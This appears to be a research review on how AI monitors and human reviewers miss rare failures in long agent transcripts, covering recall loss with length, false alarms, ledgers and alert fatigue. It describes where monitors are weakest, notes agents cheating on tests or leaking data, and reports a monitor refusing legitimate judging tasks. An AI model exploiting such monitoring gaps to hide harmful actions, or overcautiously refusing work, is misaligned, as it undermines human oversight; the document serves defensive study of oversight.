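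*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 237 AI-written solutions to difficult physics problems. Eight models looked for errors, either by reading a whole solution or by judging one step at a time with the later steps hidden. In the stepwise version, one flagged step was enough to flag the solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest monitor, flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions, as the compounding formula would suggest. If a solution had ten steps, a false-alarm rate of 16% per step would produce that result. Claude Fable 5 flagged only about 3%.

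Averaged over the eight models, however, false alarms barely compounded. The reported averages imply that the monitors flagged about 35% of error-free solutions when they went step by step and 34% when they read the whole. Their miss rate was higher step by step, at 42.2% against 38.3%, although more chances to raise an alarm should have lowered it. The most likely reason is that the stepwise monitors couldn't see later steps when they judged earlier ones, and a wrong conclusion is often the best clue that something went wrong earlier. Yeadon and colleagues warn that their comparison mixes several changes at once. The solutions were also short enough for a model to read easily in one go, unlike a transcript with hundreds of thousands of tokens.

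## Do AI monitors miss more as transcripts get longer?

In most tests, language models that read a whole transcript at once miss more failures as the harmless text around those failures grows. The size of this effect varies enormously between models, and a few show almost none. The calculations so far have assumed that a monitor recognises a failure equally well in short and long transcripts, which is often wrong for these models.

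### Dangerous actions in long coding sessions

*Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger (2026), comes closest to the conditions of real monitoring. Coding agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, but earlier tests of monitors rarely went above 100,000. Martin and Roger built longer transcripts in two ways. In the first test, they took a harmless Claude Code session and added a dangerous action to one of the agent's commands, either sending the user's data to an outside address or downloading and running a program. In the second, they joined *MonitorBench* transcripts in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall to harmless Claude Code sessions.

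The monitors were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models in early 2026. Each received the transcript with a prompt similar to one that Anthropic uses for automated monitoring. The prompt listed the kinds of harm to look for and required a true-or-false verdict.

When 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first, the monitors missed the firewall actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. These ratios don't give the miss rates, because a doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. But the monitor with the thirtyfold rise must have missed at most 1 in 30 of the actions in the original transcripts, since a miss rate can't exceed 100%.

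The commands added to Claude Code sessions were more obvious, but all three monitors were still much worse at detecting them in long transcripts than in short ones, and none caught every command in the long ones.

Failures in the middle were the hardest to detect. With 500,000 tokens before the firewall transcript and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of the failures. Recall also fell for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on, but by far less.

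Martin and Roger adjusted the prompt for each model until it flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts, but they didn't measure the false positive rate precisely. They therefore trust comparisons of one model at different lengths more than comparisons between models. Without a precise false positive rate, it's also unclear whether the monitors became worse at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones as length increased, or more reluctant to flag anything. In the second case, their false positive rate would have fallen too, and a prompt that made them flag more readily might catch some of the harmful transcripts they missed.

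A company would have trouble noticing such a decline from its alerts. Suppose the monitor's recall fell from 90% to 45% in the earlier example of a million transcripts with 100 failures. It would miss 55 failures instead of 10, but the number of alerts would fall only from 10,089 to 10,044.

### What reduced the misses

Letting the monitors reason at greater length usually raised recall. The exceptions were GPT-5.4, whose recall didn't improve on the firewall transcripts with text in front, and Opus 4.6, which didn't use the extra length it was allowed.

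Repeated checks also helped. Martin and Roger ran the monitor on each transcript repeatedly, each time up to a later action, so that a dangerous action was sometimes near the end of the text. More frequent checks caught more failures. But the monitor has to reread everything each time, so checking a million-token session every 100,000 tokens means reading 5.5 million tokens in total. Each check is also another chance for a false alarm.

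The monitors could recognise the obvious commands when the transcript stopped right after them, so Martin and Roger tried inserting a reminder after every tool call to look for malicious actions. The reminders improved detection of the obvious commands, but not of the subtler firewall actions with 300,000 tokens on each side. A reminder may get a model to look again, but it doesn't help much if the model has to work out why the action is harmful.

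Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a particular task, gave the weakest results. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on inputs of 65,000 tokens. One training set contained real transcripts with invented one-line attacks. Training on it greatly improved detection of the very similar commands in the first test, but made no statistically significant difference to detection in the firewall transcripts with text in front. Another set contained artificial records, such as a log of company spending, which the model had to check against a policy on who needed approval. Training on these records slightly improved detection of the added commands but made the firewall results worse.

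Training a monitor on one kind of harm can help it detect another. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained a model to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. On transcripts of agents taking dangerous actions, it improved 75% as much as a model trained directly on that task. Transfer from obvious failures to subtle ones in much longer transcripts seems harder, at least with the training sets tried so far.

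### Finding a sentence is easier than judging an action

Developers advertise models that can take in around a million tokens, but before 2025 the usual evidence that a model could handle long inputs was a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides a sentence in a long text and asks a question that the sentence answers. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025), a report for the software company Chroma, points out that this mostly tests whether a model can match words in the question to the same words in the text.

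A monitor has a general description of harmful behaviour rather than such a specific question, and has to decide whether any of perhaps thousands of actions fits it. The description and the action may have no words in common. To recognise the deletion of the shared cache file as a mistake, a monitor has to find both the command and the evidence that another team was still using the file, then connect them. A needle test also always contains something to find, whereas most transcripts contain no failure, so a monitor that always reported one would raise false alarms on most transcripts.

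A high score on a needle test is therefore weak evidence that a model can monitor well, though a low score would suggest that it can't. Hong and colleagues also tested models on needles that matched the question in meaning instead of wording, and on copying out a series of repeated words. Even on these simple tasks, models became less reliable as the input grew, often unevenly. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that agents searching for information gave uncertain answers too early when their inputs were long.

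### Is it the length or the surrounding text?

A longer transcript contains more text to process, and a failure makes up a smaller share of it. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) separated these two factors. It tested 15 safety classifiers, counting strict and lenient settings separately. These classifiers are fairly small models, trained mostly on short text, that judge whether a user's request or a model's reply is unsafe. The study placed unsafe and safe examples in harmless Wikipedia text, for total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words.

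On average, recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. The table gives five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | Recall, 256 words | Recall, 32,768 words | False positive rate, 256 words | False positive rate, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 18.9% | 20.1% |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 22.2% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 44.5% | 18.5% | 10.9% |
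| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | 16.3% | 43.1% |

WildGuard often failed to give a readable verdict at the longest length, and Chen and colleagues counted those failures as errors, which explains most of its false positives. LlamaGuard3's false positive rate fell, so its threshold for flagging text had in effect risen. If scores follow the normal distributions used earlier, that change alone would have lowered its recall from 66% to about 39%. Recall actually fell to 14.5%, so the model had also become worse at distinguishing unsafe text from safe text.

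To find out how much of the loss came from length itself, Chen and colleagues filled the whole input with copies of the unsafe example. Recall fell by 18 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, compared with 51 when the rest of the input was harmless, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text. When the unsafe text made up less than 0.5% of the words, the classifiers caught about a third of cases, compared with 74% of requests and 84% of replies when it made up at least half. A 30-token failure in a 300,000-token transcript is 0.01% of the text, well below that 0.5% threshold.

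Chen and colleagues also measured attention in six of the classifiers. Attention is the weight a language model gives each token, which determines how much the token influences the output. The share of attention on the unsafe text fell by a factor of 3 to 5 from the shortest to the longest inputs. In inputs of 8,000 words or more, the six classifiers caught 48% of unsafe cases. When the researchers hid everything except the unsafe text, they caught 70%. When the researchers instead hid the unsafe text and left the same amount of harmless text visible, the classifiers still flagged 24%, so some of the original catches were probably luck.

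Recall was again lowest in the middle. For user requests, the gap in recall between the ends and the middle grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at 16,384. When the surrounding text was computer code, which is closer to an agent's transcript, the six classifiers' average recall fell from 84% to 49%. Unsafe examples were slightly easier to detect when the surrounding text was on the same topic. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the model sensitive to the risk.

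A smaller test found the same combination of less flagging and lower accuracy. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three small language models numbered lists of sentences and asked which were hateful, offensive or toxic. When the models judged sentences one at a time, they missed few harmful ones but wrongly flagged many harmless ones. With lists, the share they flagged was closer to the true share, but recall was lower, and it fell further as the lists grew from 600 to 6,000 tokens. The models seemed to estimate the number of harmful sentences fairly well but had trouble identifying them.

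### How much of the transcript to show

If surrounding text makes a failure harder to spot, showing the monitor less of it might help, as long as the monitor still has what it needs to judge the action. *StepShield* tested this by having GPT-4.1-mini monitor an agent's steps one by one and varying how many of the preceding steps it could see.

| Steps shown | Recall | Early detection |
|---|---|---|
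| Current step only | 58% | 52% |
| 3 preceding steps | 60% | 56% |
| 5 preceding steps | 62% | 59% |
| All preceding steps | 60% | 55% |

Early detection is the share of flagged harmful transcripts in which the first alert came at the first harmful step or up to three steps later. Showing the monitor five preceding steps gave the best results, and the researchers conclude that showing the whole history dilutes the signal. But the comparison included only 639 harmful transcripts, so differences of 2 to 4 points could easily be due to chance. The transcripts also had at most 20 steps, and the best number of preceding steps to show could be quite different for a session with thousands. Recall is much lower here than the 95.4% reported earlier for the same monitor because this comparison used a larger set of transcripts that was also harder for this monitor.

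*StepShield* also reports that early detection fell from 71% in transcripts of 3 to 8 steps to 47% in those of 15 to 20. False alarms could explain most of this drop, even if the monitor gets no worse at spotting harmful steps in longer transcripts. The benchmark counts only the first alert, so a false alarm before the harmful step rules out early detection. Longer transcripts usually have more steps before the harmful one, and so more chances for a false alarm.

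On this set, the monitor flagged 36.4% of harmless transcripts. If its errors were independent, that would be a false positive rate of about 4% per step. The share of first alerts that came too soon would then rise from about 15% in the short transcripts to about 42% in the long ones, even if the monitor judged every step equally well. Early detection would fall by about 31%, close to the reported 34%. Counting only alerts within three steps also favours short transcripts, which may end before an alert can be late.

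### Monitors that become too suspicious

False alarms can also increase because the monitor gets worse. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) used seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, to watch an agent that read a user's emails, worked out how much she owed her friends and paid them. Each monitor read the agent's tool calls and their results, then gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The researchers lengthened the transcripts to more than 50,000 tokens, mostly by adding searches of emails and files, and made a harmless counterpart for each harmful transcript.

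Yang and colleagues measured the *suspicion gap*, the average score of the harmful transcripts minus the average score of the harmless ones. A gap of zero means the monitor is, on average, equally suspicious of both. Above 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes had a negative gap, meaning they scored the harmless transcripts higher on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. They call this "paranoia".

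The researchers modelled four kinds of failure on RULER, a set of retrieval tests from 2024. The agent either paid an address that differed slightly from the right one, paid the wrong person for a role, split a prohibited payment into smaller ones, or spent money from a budget the user had ruled out. Length mattered most for the wrong address and the split payments. For the other two kinds, the gap was small at every length.

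The prompt may partly explain that. Its instructions were that actions without explicit authorisation are not suspicious, and that the monitor should be concerned only if the agent shared sensitive information externally or used it for some other nefarious purpose. A monitor following these instructions could reasonably ignore a payment from the wrong budget.

Yang and colleagues' remedy was a *ledger*, a short, neutral list of relevant facts, such as the payments made and the user's limits on them. One model reads the full transcript and writes the ledger, and a second model gives the suspicion score using only the ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, this kept the gap above 1.5 for most kinds of failure, even in transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, improved little on the more complex kinds.

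The ledger also reduced refusals. With the standard prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge 80% to 100% of the split-payment cases, depending on their length, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering. But because the ledger's wording was neutral, the second model sometimes didn't recognise from a plain list of payments that the pattern was a bad one.

We can't calculate recall from a gap of 1.5 alone. Every harmful transcript may have scored 1.5 points higher than its harmless counterpart. Or 37.5% of them may have scored 5 instead of 1 while the rest scored the same as their counterparts, in which case the monitor would miss most failures.

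The comparison also favored the ledger. Yang and colleagues wrote a separate first-stage prompt for each of the four kinds of failure, telling the first model what to look for, but gave the standard monitor only general instructions. Some of the improvement may come from the more specific prompts rather than from splitting the work in two. A company that doesn't know which failure to expect would have to write a ledger prompt for every kind it could think of.

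Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, shows how much such a hint can matter. The monitors had to decide whether an AI service had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. Seven models averaged 58.9% balanced accuracy on these cases (the average of recall and the share of harmless cases passed, where guessing gives 50%). Adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right type raised this to 83.8%. The exchanges were very short, so length doesn't explain the low initial score.

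### Some monitors hold up

Xu also tested the effect of length. Monitors can't detect some leaks from one transcript, because the leaked value looks just like a correct one. So Xu gave them two runs of the same request, with other customers' data changed between them, and told them to raise an alert if the answers differed. The answer appeared in the middle of an agent session of 2 to 64 turns.

Two of the seven monitors, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were nearly perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average across all seven fell smoothly, but no single monitor followed that pattern. A developer could not have predicted from the short-session scores which two would fail.

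When the monitors were given only one run, they scored about 50% at every length because the transcript contained no evidence of the leak. A monitor can therefore miss a failure in a long transcript without having overlooked any evidence.

Xu's comparison task is much simpler than judging an agent's actions, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. But the large differences Xu found between models fit the other results. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost 15 points of recall while WildGuard lost 86. In Martin and Roger's test, reasoning made Opus 4.6 much more resistant to the added text.

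### Newer models and real sessions

Developers have released several stronger models since these tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had state-of-the-art scores on agent tasks with long inputs. This is a reason to expect better monitoring too, but doing a long task well is a different skill from finding someone else's mistake in a long transcript.

*Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tested more recent models, including OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini, as monitors of conversations between AI agents. The models recovered planted messages almost perfectly from the full transcripts. Gemini and Astra also distinguished harmful conversations from similar but harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.93 and no false alarms. But both had an AUROC of only 0.68 when predicting whether an agent would carry out the harmful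 action. The study wasn't designed to measure the effect of length, so its good results don't show that 800,000-token transcripts are no longer a problem for monitors.

A monitor may correctly flag a transcript without showing a reviewer where the harm is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) compared 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts. Its best monitors, which judged what the agent did, had an AUROC of 0.95 for harmful tasks divided among several requests and 0.99 for harmful instructions that reached the agent through a tool. Yet all the monitors were poor at identifying the point at which the divided tasks became harmful. A reviewer can find that point in a short conversation by reading it, but in a transcript of several hundred thousand tokens, finding it is most of the reviewer's work.

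In the same benchmark, monitors that judged the content of the text instead of the agent's actions had an AUROC of 0.52 on the harmful instructions from tools, which is almost guessing. The safety classifiers for requests and replies that Chen and colleagues tested are closer to these monitors, so the classifiers' steep losses may not be typical of monitors built for agents.

We can't combine the studies into a single curve of recall against length. Some small classifiers had lost most of their recall by 4,000 words, while Martin and Roger found large losses in leading models when they added hundreds of thousands of tokens. Stronger models can probably handle more text before they start to miss failures, but the tasks also differed, and an obvious command is easier to find than a subtle one at any length.

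Most of the long transcripts were also artificial. Researchers made them by adding harmless material to a shorter text, which let them change the length while keeping the failure the same. In a real session, the earlier text is part of the same job, and it may explain why an action was allowed or contain the instruction that the action broke. A monitor could therefore do better or worse on real sessions than on transcripts padded with unrelated work.

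Anthropic's check on Claude Code kept performing well in long sessions, which suggests that monitors don't inevitably miss more as transcripts get longer. It evaluates actions as the agent takes them, rather than judging the whole transcript once at the end. To know how a particular monitor behaves, a developer has to test it at the transcript lengths it will be used on, with failures in the middle as well as at the start and end, and measure both recall and false alarms at each length.

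## How much can human reviewers read, and how well do they find rare failures?

A person would need about 26 hours to read a 500,000-token transcript once. This assumes 0.75 words per token, a common rule of thumb for English, and a reading speed of 238 words a minute. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) estimated that speed from 190 studies as the average for silent reading of English non-fiction. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, according to *Does reading speed matter?* (Education Progress), so they would need about 21 to 36 hours. At the average speed, reading fifty such transcripts a week would take about 33 people, each reading for 40 hours.

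The monitor in the first worked example raised about 112 alerts for each real failure it found. If a reviewer had to read a 500,000-token transcript for each alert, finding one failure would take about 2,900 hours of reading, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work.

But much of an agent's transcript isn't prose. Logs and directory listings are repetitive, so a reviewer can skim them far faster than prose, though skimming is risky when the failure may be a single command between two long stretches of log output. Code usually takes longer than prose, because the reviewer has to work out what it does, often by looking at other files. Software engineers commonly advise reviewing no more than a few hundred lines an hour. At 400 lines an hour and ten tokens a line, 500,000 tokens of unfamiliar code would take 125 hours, so the 26-hour figure is only a rough guide.

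Reviewers with more than a few transcripts to check therefore have to rely on a machine to pick excerpts and write summaries. A 2,000-token excerpt takes about six minutes to read, which cuts the 2,900 hours to about 12. But a reviewer can't find a failure that the excerpt leaves out, or judge one properly without the relevant context.

### People checking an agent's work

Even with the full record in front of them, people often miss an agent's mistakes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of people using Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, 12 employees of a large technology company could follow the agent's work through a log of its steps, with summaries and screenshots. Most found this record wordy and repetitive. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in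 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 5 of 10 attempts at a recipe search, and 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza. In the failed pizza order, the agent had put three items in the basket according to the log, and the participant believed this, although the browser showed only two.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's specification. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's approach was reasonable. The third study tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study may have been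 too small to detect a moderate improvement in accuracy.

Software developers have the advantage of being able to run the agent's code. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent designed to make occasional mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that made the code fail its checks, but when defective code passed, they often missed the defect and remained confident. Some ran only generic tests that couldn't have revealed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

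In the researchers' earlier interviews with 12 regular users of AI, one person admitted to hardly looking at what an agent does unless the result doesn't work. Someone with that habit would not have caught the agent deleting the cache file, because the deletion did free up the space the agent needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work.

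Errors were common in these studies, but most of the sessions a company monitors contain no failure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticises much of the research on human oversight for using artificial checking tasks. The best evidence on the effect of rarity comes from studies of people searching images.

### People miss more when targets are rare

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, where "prevalence" means the base rate.

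Experienced professionals also miss more when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at around 1%. The hospital's 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed an average of 12%. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were clearly visible to someone who expected them.

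The two settings differed in more than prevalence, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, since no patient's treatment depended on the result. That seems reasonable, but people may also try harder when they know they are being tested.

Some failures are much rarer than 1 in 100. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2014) used data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search simulated luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The detection rate closely followed the logarithm of an item's frequency.

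These frequencies are for each kind of item, so a player who hadn't seen a particular weapon for weeks may still have found scissors and water bottles often. Rare items may also have been harder to recognise because players had less practice with them. Similarly, a transcript reviewer who sees agents cheat on tests every day might still overlook the first agent that copies private data to an outside address.

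### A higher threshold and a shorter search

In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) proposed that when targets are rare, people require more evidence before deciding that an item is a target, and they stop searching sooner when they haven't found one.

There is strong evidence that people's threshold for saying "yes" rises substantially when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found this shift, but no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from other items. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so journals may have been less likely to publish weak results, which would make the average shift too high. In most of the rare-target conditions, 2% to 5% of items were targets, and very few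 conditions were below 1%.

In an experiment reported in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007), twenty people searched for tools among other objects, and half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images with a tool | Missed, no corrections | False alarms, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
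| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

Under the normal distributions used earlier for monitors, the results without corrections correspond to a separation of 3.7 standard deviations in all three rows. Only the threshold changes, from about 2.5 to 3.2. People remained as good at telling tools from other objects but became more reluctant to say they had found one. The separations match this closely partly by luck, because there were fewer than 20 false alarms in total.

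False alarms fell by more than 90%, so giving up early could not produce this pattern by itself. Someone who examined only three quarters of each image would find about three quarters as many tools and raise about three quarters as many false alarms.

People seem to search less when targets are rare. They answer "nothing there" faster, and eye-tracking studies reviewed in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that they look at fewer objects. It's less clear how many misses this causes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Forcing them to wait before answering didn't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, and neither did showing them the parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

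Fleck and Mitroff argued more simply that people saw the tool but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They concluded that letting people correct themselves removes the effect. But misses still rose from 4% to 10% in the group that could make corrections, which had only ten people, so a real increase could easily have failed to reach statistical significance. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent, 2023) also cites an experiment in which the effect persisted when such slips were very unlikely.

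### Attention over time

A reviewer's attention can also drift. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed more as the session went on, and researchers have since found similar declines in many monitoring tasks. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in such tasks the signal disappears if the person isn't looking, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A transcript also stays available, but a reviewer whose mind has wandered has to notice the lapse before going back.

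*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lapses of attention could explain the low-prevalence effect. Sixty people looked for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, target frequency added little to predictions of accuracy that already accounted for mind wandering.

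The title overstates the evidence. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect, and several of their statistical models fitted the data almost equally well. People were asked whether their minds had wandered after they had answered, so some may have said they were distracted because they suspected a mistake, though the lack of feedback on answers should have reduced this problem. People took longer to decide that a display had no target when their minds wandered, so reviewers who take longer aren't necessarily being more careful.

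### Does this apply to reading transcripts?

The miss rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how many failures a transcript reviewer would miss. In standard visual search studies, each display takes about two seconds (Paavola and Moore, 2025, *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*), and people know what the target looks like. A transcript reviewer has to understand what an agent did and decide whether it was allowed to do it, which takes minutes or hours. At that pace, reviewers are also much less likely to press the wrong key out of habit.

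Fleck and Mitroff used the same reasoning to argue that rarity was unlikely to explain radiologists' misses, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. But Evans and colleagues later found that rarity made a large difference in the clinic, so the effect seems to persist even when experts work more slowly.

The higher threshold is the part most likely to carry over, because it depends on what a person expects to find. Caruso and colleagues describe the same shift in people deciding whether two photographs show the same face, which involves judgement more than search. Wanting more evidence for something unlikely is also often sensible. A reviewer who has opened a hundred harmless alerts has good reason to suspect that the next odd-looking command is harmless too. But missing a failure may do far more harm than spending a few minutes on another false alert.

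### Remedies

Among the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the threshold rose more in those where people were told after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find.

Without feedback, the threshold can move in the opposite direction. The psychologist David Levari and colleagues had people pick out threatening faces or unethical research proposals. As clear examples became rarer, people began to count milder ones. Reviewers of transcripts may never learn whether an alert they dismissed was real, so their standards could drift the same way. A company might then report a steady number of failures even as serious ones became rarer.

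Showing people more known targets has worked better than other ways of helping them find rare ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, and only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones. The bursts also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues repeated the burst test with 102 students and found that scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary displays helped about as much as a burst. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition.

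But the benefit was narrow. When people searched for both a T and an O, the improvement for each letter depended on how often that letter appeared among the known targets. Planting known cases of deleted files in a reviewer's queue might therefore help them find other deletions but do little to help them find a falsified report. The known targets also made up a sixth of everything people looked at in that experiment, and planting cases at that rate would take up a large share of a reviewer's day.

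Airports already insert test cases into screeners' work. Software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tells screeners when they have found one. Airports have used this mainly to train screeners and check their performance. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases didn't improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

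A second reader should help most when misses are random. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) describes earlier work in which missing a letter T once hardly changed a person's chance of missing it again in the same display. If two reviewers each missed 30% of failures, independently and at random, both would miss only 9%. But if both have raised their thresholds for reporting a failure because failures are rare, they are likely to dismiss the same ambiguous cases. Becker and colleagues note that experiments on second readers have had mixed results.

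Rewards have had mixed results too. Hadjipanayi and colleagues found that people responded faster and missed fewer targets when rarer targets earned more points than when all targets earned the same, but this didn't remove the effect. Of the earlier studies they cite, one restored detection of rare targets by offering larger rewards for them, and two others had contradictory findings.

Another approach is to ask people which item looks most like the target, instead of whether a target is present. In an experiment that Becker and colleagues describe, this eliminated the effect, but people had to pick an item in every display. When other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, the effect returned. Asking reviewers for the most suspicious action in each transcript could have the same drawback, since someone would still have to decide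 which of those actions were failures.

A monitor can also change how rare failures are among the transcripts that reviewers see. If reviewers read only alerts, the prevalence of failures in what they read equals the monitor's precision. In the worked example, that was 0.9%, close to the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's participants missed 30% of targets. At that miss rate, reviewers would recognise only 63 of the 90 failures the monitor caught. If the monitor's false positive rate fell from 1% to 0.01%, its precision would rise to 47%. That is close to the study's 50% condition, where participants missed 7% of targets, and at that miss rate reviewers would recognise 84 of the 90. These miss rates come from pictures of luggage, so the numbers are only an illustration. But reducing false alerts could help reviewers find more failures, even if the monitor catches no more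 of them.

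## What do reviewers do when most alerts are false?

Reviewers who see many false alerts often respond more slowly, read less carefully or stop reading alerts. Researchers call this *alert fatigue*. It can cause reviewers to miss failures even when a good monitor flags them, because they close the alerts unread.

Alert fatigue can have several causes that call for different remedies. Reviewers may skip some alerts because they don't have time to check them all, which would happen even if every alert were real. Fewer alerts or more reviewers would solve that. Reviewers may also have learned from false alerts not to trust the monitor. Hiring more people wouldn't restore that trust, but a lower false positive rate or better evidence with each alert might. Dismissing alerts can also become a habit, so that reviewers close even accurate ones without thinking. Retiring old alerts or changing how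 they look may help with that.

Alert fatigue is hard to measure because dismissing a false alert is the right thing to do. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed studies of drug warnings and found that doctors dismissed most warnings, but that the studies had no consistent measure of fatigue. Asking people doesn't solve this problem either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), one participant said that staff felt no fatigue because the alerts were too poor to rely on in the first place.

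### Alarms at the bedside

Hospitals have the best data on how many alarms people face. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

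Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm, and 88.8% were false. The paper calls this a false positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false, so precision was about 11%. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in most of the electrode readings, produced 45% of the alarms they checked, so the figure could be quite different in another month. Many of the true alarms didn't matter much either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. Only 12 of those episodes lasted the 30 seconds that would call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

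Unlike Drew and colleagues, who counted alarms, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied how nurses responded to them, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*. They recorded 210 hours of video of 36 nurses at a children's hospital and timed how long each nurse took to check on a patient when an alarm went off with no staff in the room. An alarm was "actionable" if it was correct and someone needed to act on it. In intensive care 87% of alarms were not actionable, and on the ordinary ward 99% were not. The table gives response times from the researchers' statistical model.

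| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the past two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

On the ward, the median response time hardly changed, from 9.8 minutes after the fewest nonactionable alarms to 8.3 minutes after the most. But the slow responses became much slower. The time it took nurses to respond to three quarters of alarms rose from 18 minutes to 58. Nurses may have usually still checked but sometimes decided not to, or they may have been busy with other patients. The study was too small to adjust for workload.

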